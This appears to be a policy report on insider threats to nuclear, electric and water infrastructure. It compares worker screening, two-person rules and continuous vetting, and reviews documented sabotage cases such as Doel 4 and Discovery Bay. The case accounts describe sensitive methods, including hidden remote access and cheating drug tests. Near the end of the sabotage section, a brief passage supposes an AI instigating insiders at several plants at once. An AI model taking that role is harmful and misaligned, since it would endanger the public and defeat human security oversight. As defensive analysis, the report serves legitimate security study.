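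The case of Bruce Ivins raises the same difficulty. Ivins was a senior anthrax researcher with a security clearance at the US Army's infectious disease institute in Maryland, and was not subject to the nuclear PRP. In autumn 2001 someone mailed at least five letters containing anthrax spores to journalists and politicians. At least 22 people fell ill and five of them died. The Justice Department eventually concluded that Ivins had sent the letters. He killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him, so no court tested the evidence. A National Research Council review in 2011 found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores came from.

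If Ivins was responsible, he was an unusual insider. Bunn and Sagan think he probably did not intend to kill anyone and that he wanted to revive official interest in anthrax, which would have brought attention and money to his vaccine work. An investigator looking for disloyalty or links to terrorists would have found nothing, because Ivins had no sympathy with America's enemies. Bunn and Sagan conclude that such checks will miss people with very poor judgement who believe they are serving a good cause.

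A medical review might have done better. A panel of psychiatrists and other experts later examined Ivins's health records and concluded that his history should have disqualified him from holding a clearance. The Army could have found that history if it had looked, so the criticism is fair. But the panel already knew the outcome when it reviewed the records. It could not say how many other scientists had similar records and never harmed anyone, which an employer would need to know before using such records to predict an attack.

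Bunn and Sagan advise managers to check whether staff actually report concerns and what happens to those who do. They also recommend treating employees well and addressing their complaints, since 92 percent of the cases in the sabotage study followed a setback at work such as a dismissal, demotion or dispute. An advantage of this approach is that managers don't have to predict which aggrieved employees might become dangerous.

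### What screening does achieve

A defender of the PRP could reply that catching spies is the wrong test, because the program also exists to keep drunk, drugged, exhausted or disturbed people away from nuclear weapons. Abrams worried much less about a lone serviceman running amok than about psychological problems that made people less efficient and reliable.

Low base rates are less of a problem when screening for impairment, because impairment is more common than spying. Suppose that 500 of the 10,000 imaginary employees abuse drugs, and that a drug test is exactly as accurate as the lie detector. It would flag 400 of the 500, along with 1,520 employees who don't abuse drugs. About one in five people flagged would be abusing drugs, whereas about one in 200 people flagged by the lie detector would be a spy. Real drug tests are far more accurate, and a laboratory can repeat them. Removing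 impaired people also helps the two-person rule, because a drunk partner may not notice a wrong act.

Some evidence suggests that testing also deters drug use. In a 1980 survey, 27 percent of American military personnel said they had used drugs in the previous 30 days. By 1985 the figure was about 14 percent among those aged 18 to 25, the heaviest users, so the overall fall may have been greater. Early surveys had found similar drug use among soldiers and civilians, but in 1985 the figure for civilians of the same age was 29 percent. Abrams attributes the change almost entirely to urine tests and zero tolerance. These surveys covered the whole military, not only people in the PRP, but they suggest that frequent testing with a definite penalty can change behaviour.

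The military had less success with alcohol, which is legal and which it did not test for in the same way. Average consumption fell by about 35 percent between 1980 and 1988, but dependence hardly changed, and decertifications for alcohol abuse rose.

It is harder to show that screening deters spies. The National Research Council accepted that polygraphs, whatever their accuracy, might discourage some people or prompt confessions if employees believed they worked. But an insider who understands the system can adapt to it. Robert Hanssen, an FBI counterintelligence officer who spied for Moscow, searched the bureau's database for his own name to see whether anyone was investigating him. According to Bunn and Sagan, he also knew how to avoid job moves that would have required a polygraph.

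## What do nuclear plants and electric utilities require of their workers?

American nuclear power plants screen and observe their workers much as the military does for nuclear weapons duty. Electric utilities must check identity and criminal records, but only for people with access to their more important control systems. Water utilities and data centres have no general federal duty to screen anyone. Two-person rules are rare in all these industries, and even at a reactor a screened worker can do many jobs alone.

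### How a nuclear plant decides whom to admit

A nuclear plant has a guarded protected area and, inside it, vital areas that contain the control room and other equipment needed to keep the reactor safe. Access authorization is the decision that a person may enter these areas without an escort. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates civilian reactors, ordered plants to control access more tightly. These orders led to more thorough background investigations, according to the Federal Register (2009), the government's official journal. The NRC then wrote stricter requirements into its permanent rules.

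The current text is the Code of Federal Regulations' *Personnel access authorization requirements for nuclear power plants*. It applies to everyone with unescorted access, to armed guards, and to anyone who could affect the plant's safety or security electronically, even from elsewhere. A network administrator who never visits the site may therefore need the same checks as an operator. For a new applicant, the plant or its contractor must:

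1. confirm her identity, using her social security number and any fingerprint results;
2. ask about her employment over the past three years, contacting every employer from the most recent year;
3. read her full credit history;
4. speak to references who are not close relatives and do not live with her;
5. review her entire criminal record;
6. give her a written psychological test, followed by a clinical interview if the results raise concerns or her job is critical;
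7. train her to recognise dangerous behaviour in colleagues, and test her on it.

The plant's reviewing official then decides whether she is trustworthy and reliable. If the official refuses her, she can ask for an independent review by the plant's management, but she cannot have access during the review.

Civilian plants are stricter than the PRP about psychological testing, because they test every applicant, but the military investigates the backgrounds of people in critical positions more thoroughly.

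The NRC also requires checks on the people who do the screening. Outside contractors who collect an applicant's information must themselves pass identity, criminal, credit, employment and character checks. This partly addresses Pedersen's question of who checks the people doing the screening.

Plants must share information about people they have refused or removed. If one plant has denied somebody access, another cannot let them in, even with an escort, until they have completed the full initial process. This makes it harder for an employer to pass a troublesome worker on to the next one, the way the Army did with Nidal Hasan.

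### Observation, drug tests and working hours

Everyone with unescorted access must take refresher training about once a year and report worrying behaviour by colleagues. If a report gives the reviewing official reason to doubt someone's reliability, the official must withdraw that person's access during the investigation. Workers must also report their own arrests and criminal charges, and the official must reconsider their access the same day.

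Plants update workers' criminal and credit checks at least every five years. For critical jobs, they update these checks every three years, and workers also need a new psychological assessment every five years. These jobs include reactor operators, armed guards, network administrators and the people who grant access. At least every 31 days, managers must approve the list of people allowed into each vital area and remove anyone who no longer needs access.

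A separate set of rules, Part 26 of Title 10, covers fitness for duty. Plants must carry out enough random drug and alcohol tests each year to equal half the number of workers covered. Some people are selected more than once, so fewer than half are tested. If every selection is independent, the chance that a given worker faces at least one test in a year is about 39 percent:

1 − e^(−0.5) ≈ 0.39

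The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) reports that attempts to cheat on the test account for 25 to 30 percent of drug testing violations each year. Workers usually do this by submitting a sample that is not their own. Those who are caught lose access permanently.

Part 26 also limits the working hours of operators, guards and certain other staff. They may normally work no more than 16 hours in any 24, 26 hours in any 48, and 72 hours in any seven days. In most cases they must also have a break of at least ten hours between shifts. The PRP, by comparison, largely leaves it to commanders to notice when someone is too tired to work safely.

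### Where one person may act alone

Section 73.55 of the same regulations requires every plant to have an insider mitigation program. The program combines access authorization, fitness for duty, cybersecurity and physical protection to limit the harm an insider could do to the reactor or its spent fuel. It does not impose a general two-person rule, and workers allowed to enter a vital area unescorted may be there without anyone watching them.

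Two requirements come closer to the military's approach:

- Each plant has two alarm stations. An operator in one cannot switch off a detector or unlock a door to a protected or vital area without the knowledge and agreement of the operator in the other.
- While a reactor is running, a senior operator must be in the control room and another licensed operator must be at the controls.

The alarm station requirement is a true two-person rule, and it keeps the two people apart, as the Air Force does with its launch control centres. The control room requirement is weaker because it puts two qualified people in the same room but does not require both to approve every movement of a control.

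Many other workers can act alone. Non-licensed operators run pumps, valves and other equipment on instructions from the control room, and mostly work outside it. The Code of Federal Regulations treats their jobs as critical and requires more frequent checks, but does not require a partner. Guards patrol areas that contain important equipment, and a second worker may check a valve's position afterwards. These measures can reveal tampering, but they do not prevent it as a partner beside the operator might.

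The difference between the rules for reactors and warheads is partly justified. Reactors have duplicate safety systems, so one wrongly closed valve should not release radiation. A no-lone zone covering every vital area would also require plants to pair staff for thousands of routine tasks. But duplicate systems give less protection against an insider who knows how they work and has time alone with more than one of them.

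The NRC sets a different test for sites that handle the most sensitive nuclear material, such as fuel that could be used in a weapon. A regulation reproduced by FindLaw requires these sites to identify every job in which a person could steal material or commit dangerous sabotage. This includes acting alone, with help from someone who lacks the higher clearance, by directing someone else, or by coercing a colleague, which few screening rules consider.

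### What the NRC wants to change

President Trump signed an executive order in May 2025 directing the NRC to rewrite its regulations and reduce unnecessary burdens in reactor security. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission published its proposal for security and fitness for duty on 26 June 2026. These are the main changes for workers:

| Requirement | Current rule | Proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Random testing of most plant employees | 50% a year | 25% a year |
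| Credit checks after admission | Every 5 years, or 3 for critical jobs | None |
| Annual review by a supervisor | Everyone | Only people whom the supervisor does not see often enough to judge |
| Fitness-for-duty refresher training | Every year | Every 2 years |
| Audit of a plant's access program | Every 2 years | Every 3 years |
| Work-hour limits when staff must stay on site because of outside conditions | The plant needs waivers or an exemption | Alternative limits for up to 60 days |

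Halving the testing rate would reduce a worker's chance of facing a random test in a given year from about 39 to 22 percent, on the same assumption as before. Licensed operators, security staff, the people who run the testing, and supervisors of safety or security work would stay at the 50 percent testing rate. The NRC justifies the lower rate with about 35 years of results, in which contractors tested positive two to three times as often as plant employees. These results support treating the two groups differently, but they don't show that employees would avoid drugs if they expected fewer tests, since the current testing rate may be one reason so few test positive.

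The NRC argues that repeating credit checks adds little, because criminal record updates and observation by colleagues are better at revealing problems. It cites operating experience but gives no figures in its explanation. TransUnion's testimony in Oregon also suggested that the case for using credit reports to predict dishonesty is weak. But neither an initial credit check nor criminal record updates can reveal a debt that a worker runs up five years later. The plant would depend on a colleague noticing the debt or the worker admitting it.

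Dropping the annual review for supervisors who see their staff regularly would save paperwork, and a supervisor who works beside someone every day probably learns more about them than a form can record. But the review also makes supervisors consider each worker's reliability at least once a year, which people who work closely together may otherwise avoid doing.

Parts of the proposal would make the rules stricter or easier to enforce. Plants could use saliva instead of urine for any drug test, and a collector would watch the worker give the sample, which would make cheating harder. Small plants would have to pool their workers with other sites' workers for random selection, so that staff could not guess when a test was due. Plants that joined an FBI service that automatically reports new arrests as they happen could repeat some criminal checks less often.

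The proposal also replaces the aim of "high assurance" that workers are trustworthy with "reasonable assurance". The NRC's commissioners decided in 2016 that the two phrases meant the same thing in practice, although the new one sounds like a lower standard.

The largest reductions would apply to plants that can show that no attack within the NRC's planning assumptions could cause a serious release of radiation, even if nobody intervened. These plants would not have to give psychological assessments or run full training in behavioural observation, and could instead advise staff to report anything suspicious. Similar terms already exist for some advanced reactors under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Access authorization program for commercial nuclear plants*. Lighter screening is sensible if the safety analysis is right, since even a malicious worker could not cause a major release, but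 if the analysis has missed something, the plant will have fewer ways to notice such a worker. Pillsbury, a law firm, describes a second proposal that would create a separate fitness-for-duty framework for microreactors.

In *NRC Proposes Major Modernization of Nuclear Security Requirements*, Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) chairman Ho Nieh argued that the existing rules reflected the threats and technologies of the past. The NRC expects the proposed changes, many of which do not concern workers, to save the industry and the agency about $45 million to $52 million a year.

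None of these changes is in force yet. In February, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Rulemaking Activities Planned* (2026) listed 23 November 2026 as the planned date for the final rule. By September, that date had moved to 12 January 2027, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026).

With fewer reports and audits, the NRC would rely more on its own inspections while it is losing staff. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May that the agency had lost its most experienced people, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*.

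### What electric utilities must check

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes mandatory standards for the high-voltage grid, subject to approval by federal regulators in the United States. Its standard on personnel is CIP-004. Version 7, which took effect in January 2024, requires utilities to do the following for people with electronic access or unescorted physical access to the control systems it covers:

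- confirm the person's identity;
- check their criminal history for the past seven years, and repeat the check at least every seven years;
- train them in cybersecurity before granting access, and again at least every 15 months;
- remove their ability to enter alone or connect remotely within 24 hours of a dismissal or other termination;
- after a transfer, revoke access they no longer need by the end of the next calendar day.

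The 24-hour deadline addresses a real danger, since many of the saboteurs in the study that Bunn and Sagan cite had been fired or had suffered another setback at work. But it applies only after the job ends, so an employee who has just lost a promotion, or who expects to lose their job next month, keeps the same access.

CIP-004 does not require a utility to look at a worker's finances or mental health, test for drugs, or train colleagues to watch for signs of trouble. NERC lets each utility decide which convictions disqualify a worker. Someone with a clean record and large gambling debts would pass the background check, and the utility might not check again for seven years.

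The standard also leaves out many workers and sites. NERC sorts control systems by how much damage their failure or misuse could do to the grid. The full checks apply to high-impact systems, such as those in the largest control centres, and to medium-impact systems with certain outside network connections. Medium-impact sites include many of the largest power stations and highest-voltage substations. Low-impact systems have simpler security rules with no background check, and the standards don't cover most local distribution networks. A line worker who opens a switch by hand on a neighbourhood network may therefore do a critical job without any federal screening.

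CIP-004 has no two-person rule either. Another NERC standard, COM-002, involves a second person when an operator gives a spoken instruction to change equipment on the grid. The recipient must normally repeat the instruction, and the operator must confirm that the repetition is correct. This catches misheard words, but the recipient does not have to judge whether the instruction is wise or honest.

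### Water, data centres and British reactors

America's Water Infrastructure Act of 2018 requires water systems serving more than 3,300 people to assess their risks, including deliberate attacks, and to prepare emergency plans. The act does not require background checks. States license water operators, but mainly to ensure they are competent. A federal security program for high-risk chemical plants included background checks, but it exempted public water systems, and its legal authority lapsed in July 2023.

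No general federal rule requires data centres to screen their workers. Centres that handle classified government work need staff with security clearances, and other customers can require background checks by contract. The level of screening therefore depends more on whose data a centre holds than on how much losing the centre would harm the public.

Britain gives the state a larger role in screening reactor workers. Under the Nuclear Industries Security Regulations 2003, operators follow security plans that the nuclear regulator approves, and the government vets staff at a level that depends on their access. A Counter-Terrorist Check covers criminal and security service records, while a Security Check also covers finances. Britain has no equivalent of the NRC's national rate for random drug tests, so operators set their own testing policies.

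| | PRP | US reactors | US grid under CIP-004 | British reactors | US water utilities and data centres |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Commander | Plant official | Utility | Government vetting staff | Employer |
| Criminal record | Yes | Yes | Past 7 years | Yes | No general duty |
| Finances | Yes | Yes | No | At higher clearance levels | No general duty |
| Mental health | Records, with an examination if needed | Written test for everyone | No | No routine test | No general duty |
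| Drug tests | Every year | Random, at a 50% annual rate | No | Operator's policy | No general duty |
| Continued observation | Yes | Yes | No | Some, through vetting follow-up | No general duty |
| Repeat background checks | Every 5 years, plus automated checks | Every 5 years, or 3 for critical jobs | Every 7 years | Depends on clearance | No general duty |
| Two-person rule | In no-lone zones | Alarm stations; two licensed staff in the control room | No | Depends on the site's plan | No general duty |

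Many employers with no federal duty to run background checks still run them, but they cannot use the information that nuclear plants share with one another. If a plant refuses a worker who then applies to a water utility, the utility does not have to ask why, and the plant generally cannot release its records without the worker's consent.

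## What damage have insiders done to power, water and industrial plants?

Insiders have wrecked a reactor's turbine, spilled raw sewage and let poorly disinfected water into a town's supply. None of the eight cases below is known to have killed anyone. Seven are well documented, mostly by courts, prosecutors or regulators. The eighth, at the Natanz uranium enrichment plant in Iran, comes from press reports that no government has confirmed.

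| Case | Position and motive | Access at the time | Second person required? | Damage | Discovery and legal outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surry nuclear plant, Virginia, 1979 | Two trainee reactor operators; wanted to publicise safety complaints | Current | No | 62 of 64 new fuel assemblies contaminated; little or no lasting damage | Fuel inspection; two years in prison each |
| Koeberg nuclear plant, South Africa, 1982 | Contract worker; opposed apartheid | Current | No sign of one | Explosions on a reactor that had not yet started up | Obvious at once; he escaped and never stood trial |
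| Maroochy Shire sewage system, Australia, 2000 | Contractor's former employee; the council had refused him a job | Should have ended | No | About 800,000 litres of raw sewage spilled | Police found control equipment in his car; two years in prison |
| Doel 4 nuclear plant, Belgium, 2014 | Employee or subcontractor, never identified; motive unknown | Current | Only afterwards | Turbine wrecked; reactor idle for four and a half months | Automatic shutdown; seven-year inquiry ended without a charge |
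| Post Rock water district, Kansas, 2019 | Former employee; motive not established | Should have ended | No | Plant shut down and a filter turned off | Investigators traced his phone; guilty plea |
| Discovery Bay water plant, California, 2021 | Contractor's former technician; motive not established | Should have ended | No | Monitoring and protection software removed | Discovery not described in the indictment; six months' home confinement |
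| Stoughton water system, Massachusetts, 2022 | Water department worker; motive not disclosed | Unclear | No sign of one | Insufficiently disinfected water entered the supply | Discovery not disclosed; about one day in custody |
| Natanz enrichment plant, Iran, about 2007 (press reports) | Engineer reportedly recruited by Dutch intelligence | Reportedly current | Unknown | Said to have brought in software that sabotaged centrifuges | Journalists reported it years later; no prosecution |

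### Two colleagues at Surry

In May 1979 the Surry power station was storing 64 new fuel assemblies in a locked, alarmed building. Entry required a coded card, which the utility issued only after background screening, according to the NRC's *Information Notice No. 79-12, Attempted Damage to New Fuel Assemblies* (1979). During an inspection on 7 May, staff found that somebody had tampered with the protective liners on 62 of the assemblies and poured a caustic substance onto the fuel. A vice-president of the utility thought the damage was very slight, if any, and that cleaning might take no more than two weeks, according to NZPA-Reuter's *F.B.I. suspects attempt to sabotage N-plant*.

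A month later, two employees training to be reactor operators said at a press conference that they had done it. The Texas Observer (1981) reported that they wanted to draw attention to what they considered safety problems at the plant, but the NRC investigated their claims and refuted most of them.

Prosecutors charged each man with four felonies and a misdemeanour. The judge dismissed the charges of conspiracy, breaking and entering, and minor property damage, mainly because the utility had authorised both men to enter vital areas unescorted, according to the NRC's *Information Notice No. 79-12A, Attempted Damage to New Fuel Assemblies* (1979). The locks and alarm had not stopped them for the same reason. The jury convicted both men of intentionally damaging a facility that supplied electricity and set the minimum sentence of two years each.

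### The saboteur nobody found at Doel

Somebody at Doel 4, a large reactor near Antwerp, did far more damage and was never caught. On 5 August 2014, about 65,000 litres of the steam turbine's lubricating oil drained away in 37 minutes, according to VRT NWS's *Enquiry into Doel 4 sabotage centres on terrorism*. The reactor shut down automatically. The turbine is outside the nuclear part of the plant, and the Belgian regulator found no effect on the safety of workers or the public. Within a week, the regulator concluded that a worker had probably released the oil deliberately, according to World Nuclear News's *Doel 4 shuts down after worker action* (2014).

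The operator, Electrabel, stood to lose €40 million in income for every month the reactor was idle, according to Power Engineering's *Electrabel confirms Doel 4 nuclear power plant sabotage* (2014). About 600 people worked on the turbine before the reactor restarted on 19 December, according to Electrabel's *Doel 4*. At €40 million a month, the outage would have cost about €180 million, on top of repairs that VRT NWS put at €30 million. *A Worst Practices Guide to Preventing Leaks, Attacks, Theft, and Sabotage* (Bunn and Sagan, 2018) puts the damage somewhat lower, at about $200 million.

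The investigating magistrate closed the criminal investigation after seven years without charging anyone. Investigators concluded that the saboteur was an employee or subcontractor with a legitimate reason to be in the area, according to The Brussels Times' *Enquiry into nuclear plant sabotage comes to no conclusion*. They also found locks filled with glue and pumps that somebody had shut down. But the plant had no cameras near the spot, and the best witness description was of an unknown man in dark clothing and glasses or goggles.

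No one has identified the culprit, so the motive is not established. Investigators at one stage focused on terrorism. Bunn and Sagan state that the saboteur did not intend to release radiation, and the choice of a turbine fits their claim, but the claim can only be an inference.

The suspicion of terrorism was plausible because Doel had already given a future terrorist access to a vital area. Ilyass Boughalab passed a security review in 2009 and left in late 2012 to fight in Syria, where he was reportedly killed. A Belgian court later convicted him as a member of a terrorist group. He could not have carried out the sabotage himself, because he had left almost two years earlier. According to Bunn and Sagan, he was radicalized after his background check, over a period of months. A check repeated every five years could easily miss a change that fast.

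After the sabotage Electrabel made several changes at the plant:

- it greatly increased the number of cameras;
- it put additional locks on major installations;
- it closed certain areas to staff;
- it tightened access controls;
- it gave all staff further instruction in security.

The plant also adopted a "four eyes" rule, which requires at least two people to be present whenever anyone visits a strategic area. As The Brussels Times describes it, the rule is weaker than the American two-person rule for warheads, because two workers from different trades could satisfy it without either understanding what the other was doing. Closing areas to staff who have no reason to enter may have been the better measure, since it denies most of the workforce the opportunity to do damage there and needs no extra people.

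Electrabel had less control over screening. The company says it cannot admit anyone to a nuclear plant, even its own staff, without approval from Belgium's nuclear regulator and the country's national security authority.

### Access that outlasted the job

In three of the cases the saboteur no longer worked for the organisation that had given him access. Vitek Boden had worked for the contractor that installed radio controls at Maroochy Shire's sewage pumping stations, in Queensland. He resigned, applied to the council for work and was turned down. Between February and April 2000 he repeatedly interfered with the pumps, and sewage ran into parks, rivers and a hotel's grounds. The control system was new, so engineers at first took the failures for ordinary faults. Police eventually stopped his car and found a computer and radio equipment inside.

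Wyatt Travnichek's job at Post Rock, a rural water district in Kansas, included logging in remotely to monitor the plant after hours. He resigned in January 2019. On 27 March, someone used the remote login to shut the plant down, and investigators established that the command had come from Travnichek's phone while he had it with him. The district served more than 1,500 retail and ten wholesale customers across eight counties, according to the indictment in *United States of America v. Wyatt Travnichek* (U.S. District Court, District of Kansas, 2021).

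Travnichek told investigators that he had been drunk and remembered nothing of the night. He pleaded guilty, and both sides recommended a prison sentence of a year and a day, according to *Kansas Man Pleads Guilty to Water Facility Tampering* (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Kansas, 2021). He had got in with a passcode that staff shared, according to *Man pleads guilty to shutting down rural Kansas water system* (AP). A shared code is awkward to revoke because removing one person means giving everyone else a new one.

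The Discovery Bay case involved a more skilled insider. Rambler Gallo maintained the instruments and control computers at a plant serving about 15,000 residents, and had full access to its control system. His employer, a contractor, kept that system on a private network with no direct connection to the internet, but while he worked there Gallo installed software that let him reach the network from his own computer. He resigned on 9 December 2020. Prosecutors alleged in *United States of America v. Rambler Gallo* (U.S. District Court, Northern District of California, 2023) that 37 days later he used this route to remove the software that monitored water pressure, filtration and chemical levels. He then turned off the servers, according to *Tracy Resident Charged With Computer Attack On Discovery Bay Water Treatment Facility* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, 2023).

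In his plea agreement, Gallo admitted installing the remote access. Prosecutors argued that he had planned his actions to be as disruptive as possible and called them a potential threat to the community's health. Local News Matters' *Technician whose actions threatened safety of Discovery Bay's water supply sentenced* (2024) reported that he was sentenced to six months of home confinement and three years of probation. KTVU's *Man sentenced for deliberately disabling East Bay water treatment plant computer system* reported that he also had to pay $44,250 in restitution.

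A 24-hour deadline for removing access, like the one for electric utilities, would have covered both resignations, but it might not have been enough at Discovery Bay. Gallo had built his own way in, so the contractor would have had to search for it as well as cancel any accounts it knew about. At Maroochy, Boden could still get in after his job ended because he knew the system and had radio equipment.

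The most recently sentenced case was technically much simpler. On the evening of 29 November 2022, Robert Bullock went into a pumping station in Stoughton and switched off the disinfection of the town's drinking water. Prosecutors asked for a year and a day in prison. In July 2025 the judge instead sentenced him to time served, about one day, and three years of supervised release, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Massachusetts, in *Former Stoughton Water Department Employee Sentenced for Tampering With Drinking Water* (2025). The announcement calls Bullock a former employee but leaves open whether he had already left the job that night. The town should have taken back his means of entry if he had left, but if he still worked there, he was one of many water workers who visit pumping stations alone.

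### Accomplices and paymasters

One person acted alone in four of the seven documented cases (Maroochy, Post Rock, Discovery Bay and Stoughton). Two people worked together at Surry. Rodney Wilkinson planted the explosives at Koeberg with backing from the African National Congress. Nobody knows whether the saboteur at Doel had help. Three cases involved former staff, or four if Bullock had already left.

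No outsider is known to have paid any of these people, though payment remains possible at Doel. The known motives were grievances or causes. Bunn and Sagan think many saboteurs at nuclear plants wanted to send management a message. That description fits the Surry trainees better than Wilkinson, who opposed the South African state.

Insiders seem to work together more often in large thefts than in sabotage. Bunn and Sagan cite a Sandia study of major heists in which groups of insiders were more common than single ones. Yet nuclear security experts in a recent survey generally considered a lone insider credible but not a conspiracy. One likely reason for the difference between theft and sabotage is that a heist produces money to share, while a saboteur can offer a colleague only a share of the risk. If an outsider paid for sabotage, more pairs like the one at Surry might form.

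Natanz is the only case on the list with a foreign state behind it, and the least certain. In January 2024 the Dutch newspaper *de Volkskrant* reported that Dutch intelligence had recruited a Dutch engineer who brought an early version of Stuxnet into the plant in 2007. Stuxnet was malicious software, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, that sabotaged the centrifuges Iran used to enrich uranium. An earlier report, published by Yahoo News in 2019, had described the recruit as an Iranian. It is not clear how he was rewarded, or whether he knew what he was carrying. If he did not, he was a deceived insider as well as a recruited one. (Hiring saboteurs online, a newer method, comes up later with other forms of recruitment.)

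### What a second person would have changed

A two-person rule would have been most likely to work at Koeberg, Doel and Stoughton, where someone did the damage by hand, on site. An honest partner at Doel could have objected at once or raised the alarm while the oil was still draining. At Stoughton, a partner could have switched the disinfection back on. Even a partner too frightened to intervene could have named the culprit, which would have spared Belgium much of a seven-year investigation.

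A two-person rule would not have stopped the Surry trainees. Both had the right access cards, had passed the screening, and knew enough about the plant to count as qualified partners, so they could have satisfied the rule by entering the fuel building together.

The saboteurs at Maroochy, Post Rock and Discovery Bay acted remotely, so a no-lone zone would have made no difference. An electronic two-person rule might have. If the control system at Discovery Bay had required a second administrator to approve the removal of its main software, Gallo's command would not have taken effect without that approval. Small utilities would find this hard to staff, though. Post Rock kept nobody at the plant at night, so one employee monitored it remotely after hours, and a second approver would have had to be awake too. Cancelling old passcodes costs much less and would have kept out the Post Rock intruder.

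If the reports are right, the sabotage at Natanz would have been the hardest to prevent. A partner beside the engineer would have seen him installing equipment, which was his job. A partner who can recognise a wrong act does not help when the harmful part is hidden inside a machine and even the installer may not know it is there.

### The cases nobody knows about

These cases are a poor sample of insider sabotage, because each had to be noticed, recognised as deliberate and made public. Bunn and Sagan mention an NRC study that counted 32 possibly deliberate damaging acts at 24 American reactors and reactor construction sites between 1974 and 1980, and attributed most of them to insiders. Yet when the damage at Surry came to light in 1979, the utility thought it might be the first attempted sabotage of an American nuclear plant, which suggests how little companies knew about incidents at one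 another's sites. Bunn and Sagan point out that the nuclear industry routinely shares reports of safety failures but has nothing comparable for security.

Some sabotage does no visible harm until an emergency. In 2012, workers at the San Onofre nuclear plant in California found that a backup diesel generator, which powers safety equipment if outside power fails, would not have worked if needed. An internal investigation found evidence of possible tampering. The reactor was shut down at the time, so the consequences were small. If the fault had been discovered only during a power failure, investigators might have blamed poor maintenance.

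The missing cases probably include few with many deaths, since a disaster at a power or water plant would bring a long investigation. To that extent, the absence of deaths is real evidence that the kind of sabotage seen so far seldom kills. But seven cases cannot establish how seldom. Suppose that 35 percent of such attacks killed somebody. The chance that seven independent attacks would all pass without a death is:

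(1 − 0.35)^7 ≈ 0.05

Seven cases without a death are only just enough to rule out a fatality rate of 35 percent at the usual 5 percent significance level. That calculation also assumes the cases are a fair sample, which they are not.

The figures are even weaker evidence about attackers with other aims. The Surry trainees tampered with fuel that had not yet gone into a reactor and then told the press about it. Wilkinson attacked a plant that had not begun to operate. People who want to kill on a large scale seem to have rarely tried insider sabotage. Research that Bunn and Sagan summarised in 2018 found that jihadist writings rarely mentioned nuclear tactics and never mentioned using nuclear insiders. It also found no known case of jihadists recruiting a nuclear insider for theft or sabotage. Plants therefore have little experience defending against attackers who want to kill many people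 and have inside help.

Most of the known saboteurs acted at a single site and had to rely on their own knowledge. A more capable instigator, whether an intelligence service or an AI, could supply technical knowledge that the worker lacked, choose the moment when an outage would do most harm, and approach people at several plants at once. Engineered protections would still limit the damage, as the automatic shutdown at Doel did regardless of who had drained the oil or why. But an instigator who understood the plant could look for a second worker with access to the backup.

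## Can continuous monitoring catch a worker who is bribed or coerced?

Continuous vetting means automated, ongoing checks of criminal, financial and other records. The US government now applies it to people with security clearances, including those who handle nuclear weapons. It picks up arrests and unpaid debts much sooner than occasional checks do, so it is better suited to cases like Ilyass Boughalab's at Doel, in which a worker changes after passing a background check. But a small bribe or a threat may leave no trace in the records.

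### How it replaced the periodic investigation

Investigators used to re-examine clearance holders every five to ten years. In the meantime, someone could run up debts or face criminal charges without the officials who controlled their access finding out. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which is responsible for 85 percent of federal clearance decisions according to DCSA's *Personnel Vetting (PV)* (2025), now runs most of the checks that replaced those investigations. According to DCSA's *Continuous Vetting*, the process works roughly as follows:

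1. Software compares each person's details with records of crime, terrorism, foreign travel, credit and other financial activity, and with public records.
2. A match, such as an arrest or a foreclosure, produces an alert.
3. DCSA staff check whether the alert is valid and serious enough to pursue.
4. If it is, investigators gather the facts and adjudicators decide whether the person should keep the clearance.
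5. The person keeps their access, works with DCSA to fix the problem, or has the clearance suspended or revoked.

According to ClearanceJobs' *Security Clearance Process*, the financial checks use credit reports and data from two other sources: LexisNexis, a commercial data company, and FinCEN, the Treasury office that collects banks' reports of suspicious transactions. An FBI service called Rap Back sends a notice when a person's criminal record changes, and DCSA (2026) is extending it to more contractors.

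Periodic reinvestigations have almost disappeared. Agencies scheduled 7,716 of them in the first three months of 2025 but only 73 between April and June 2026, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report*. The council, which oversees the reform, reports that DCSA stopped offering them at the end of June, with a few exceptions. DCSA (2026) announced in May that contractors' staff must still submit an updated questionnaire every five years. The Energy Department reinvestigates people only if it cannot resolve an alert or something they reported about themselves, according to the minutes of a government and industry committee, NISPPAC (2026).

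The PRP's manual calls for a new investigation every five years. But according to *Trusted Workforce 2.0 and NBIS* (Jones, 2026), an article for a recruitment site, a 2020 directive treats people in national security posts as meeting such requirements if they are in an adequate continuous vetting program. The program's automated checks have therefore probably replaced the repeat investigation for most people in the PRP.

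DCSA's director said in December 2024 that the agency had enrolled roughly four million clearance holders in continuous vetting, according to Defense One (2025). By June 2026, 78 percent of the wider vetted federal workforce, which includes many people without clearances, was enrolled. The council still rated progress on managing risk as "Poor" because improvements to continuous vetting were late. Vetting of clearance holders is at the second of three stages, and the council does not expect the most complete stage until fiscal year 2028.

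The next stage depends on a new computer system that the Defense Department had expected to finish in 2019. Czyz (2026) told Congress in *Personnel Vetting*, testimony for GAO, that the department had spent $2.4 billion on the new system and its predecessors by 2024 and expected to spend another $2.2 billion by 2031. The checks still run on older systems, and a third of the agencies GAO surveyed said the delays had disrupted continuous vetting.

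### What the alerts have found

For every hundred people enrolled, continuous vetting produces about 1.13 alerts a quarter that require action and that nobody had already reported, according to the edition for late 2025 of the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report*. For four million people, that would be:

4,000,000 × 0.0113 ≈ 45,000 alerts a quarter

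Czyz reported that alerts requiring review rose from about 30,000 a quarter in fiscal year 2023 to over 100,000 in the spring of 2025. Jones estimated, by measuring the bars of an official chart that gives no figures, that new alerts peaked at about 125,000 a quarter that summer and then fell to about 50,000.

But the backlog of alerts that need an investigator rose from 9,000 to 27,000 between April and June 2026, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics*. A warning that someone has just taken a bribe is of little use if no one investigates it until after the sabotage.

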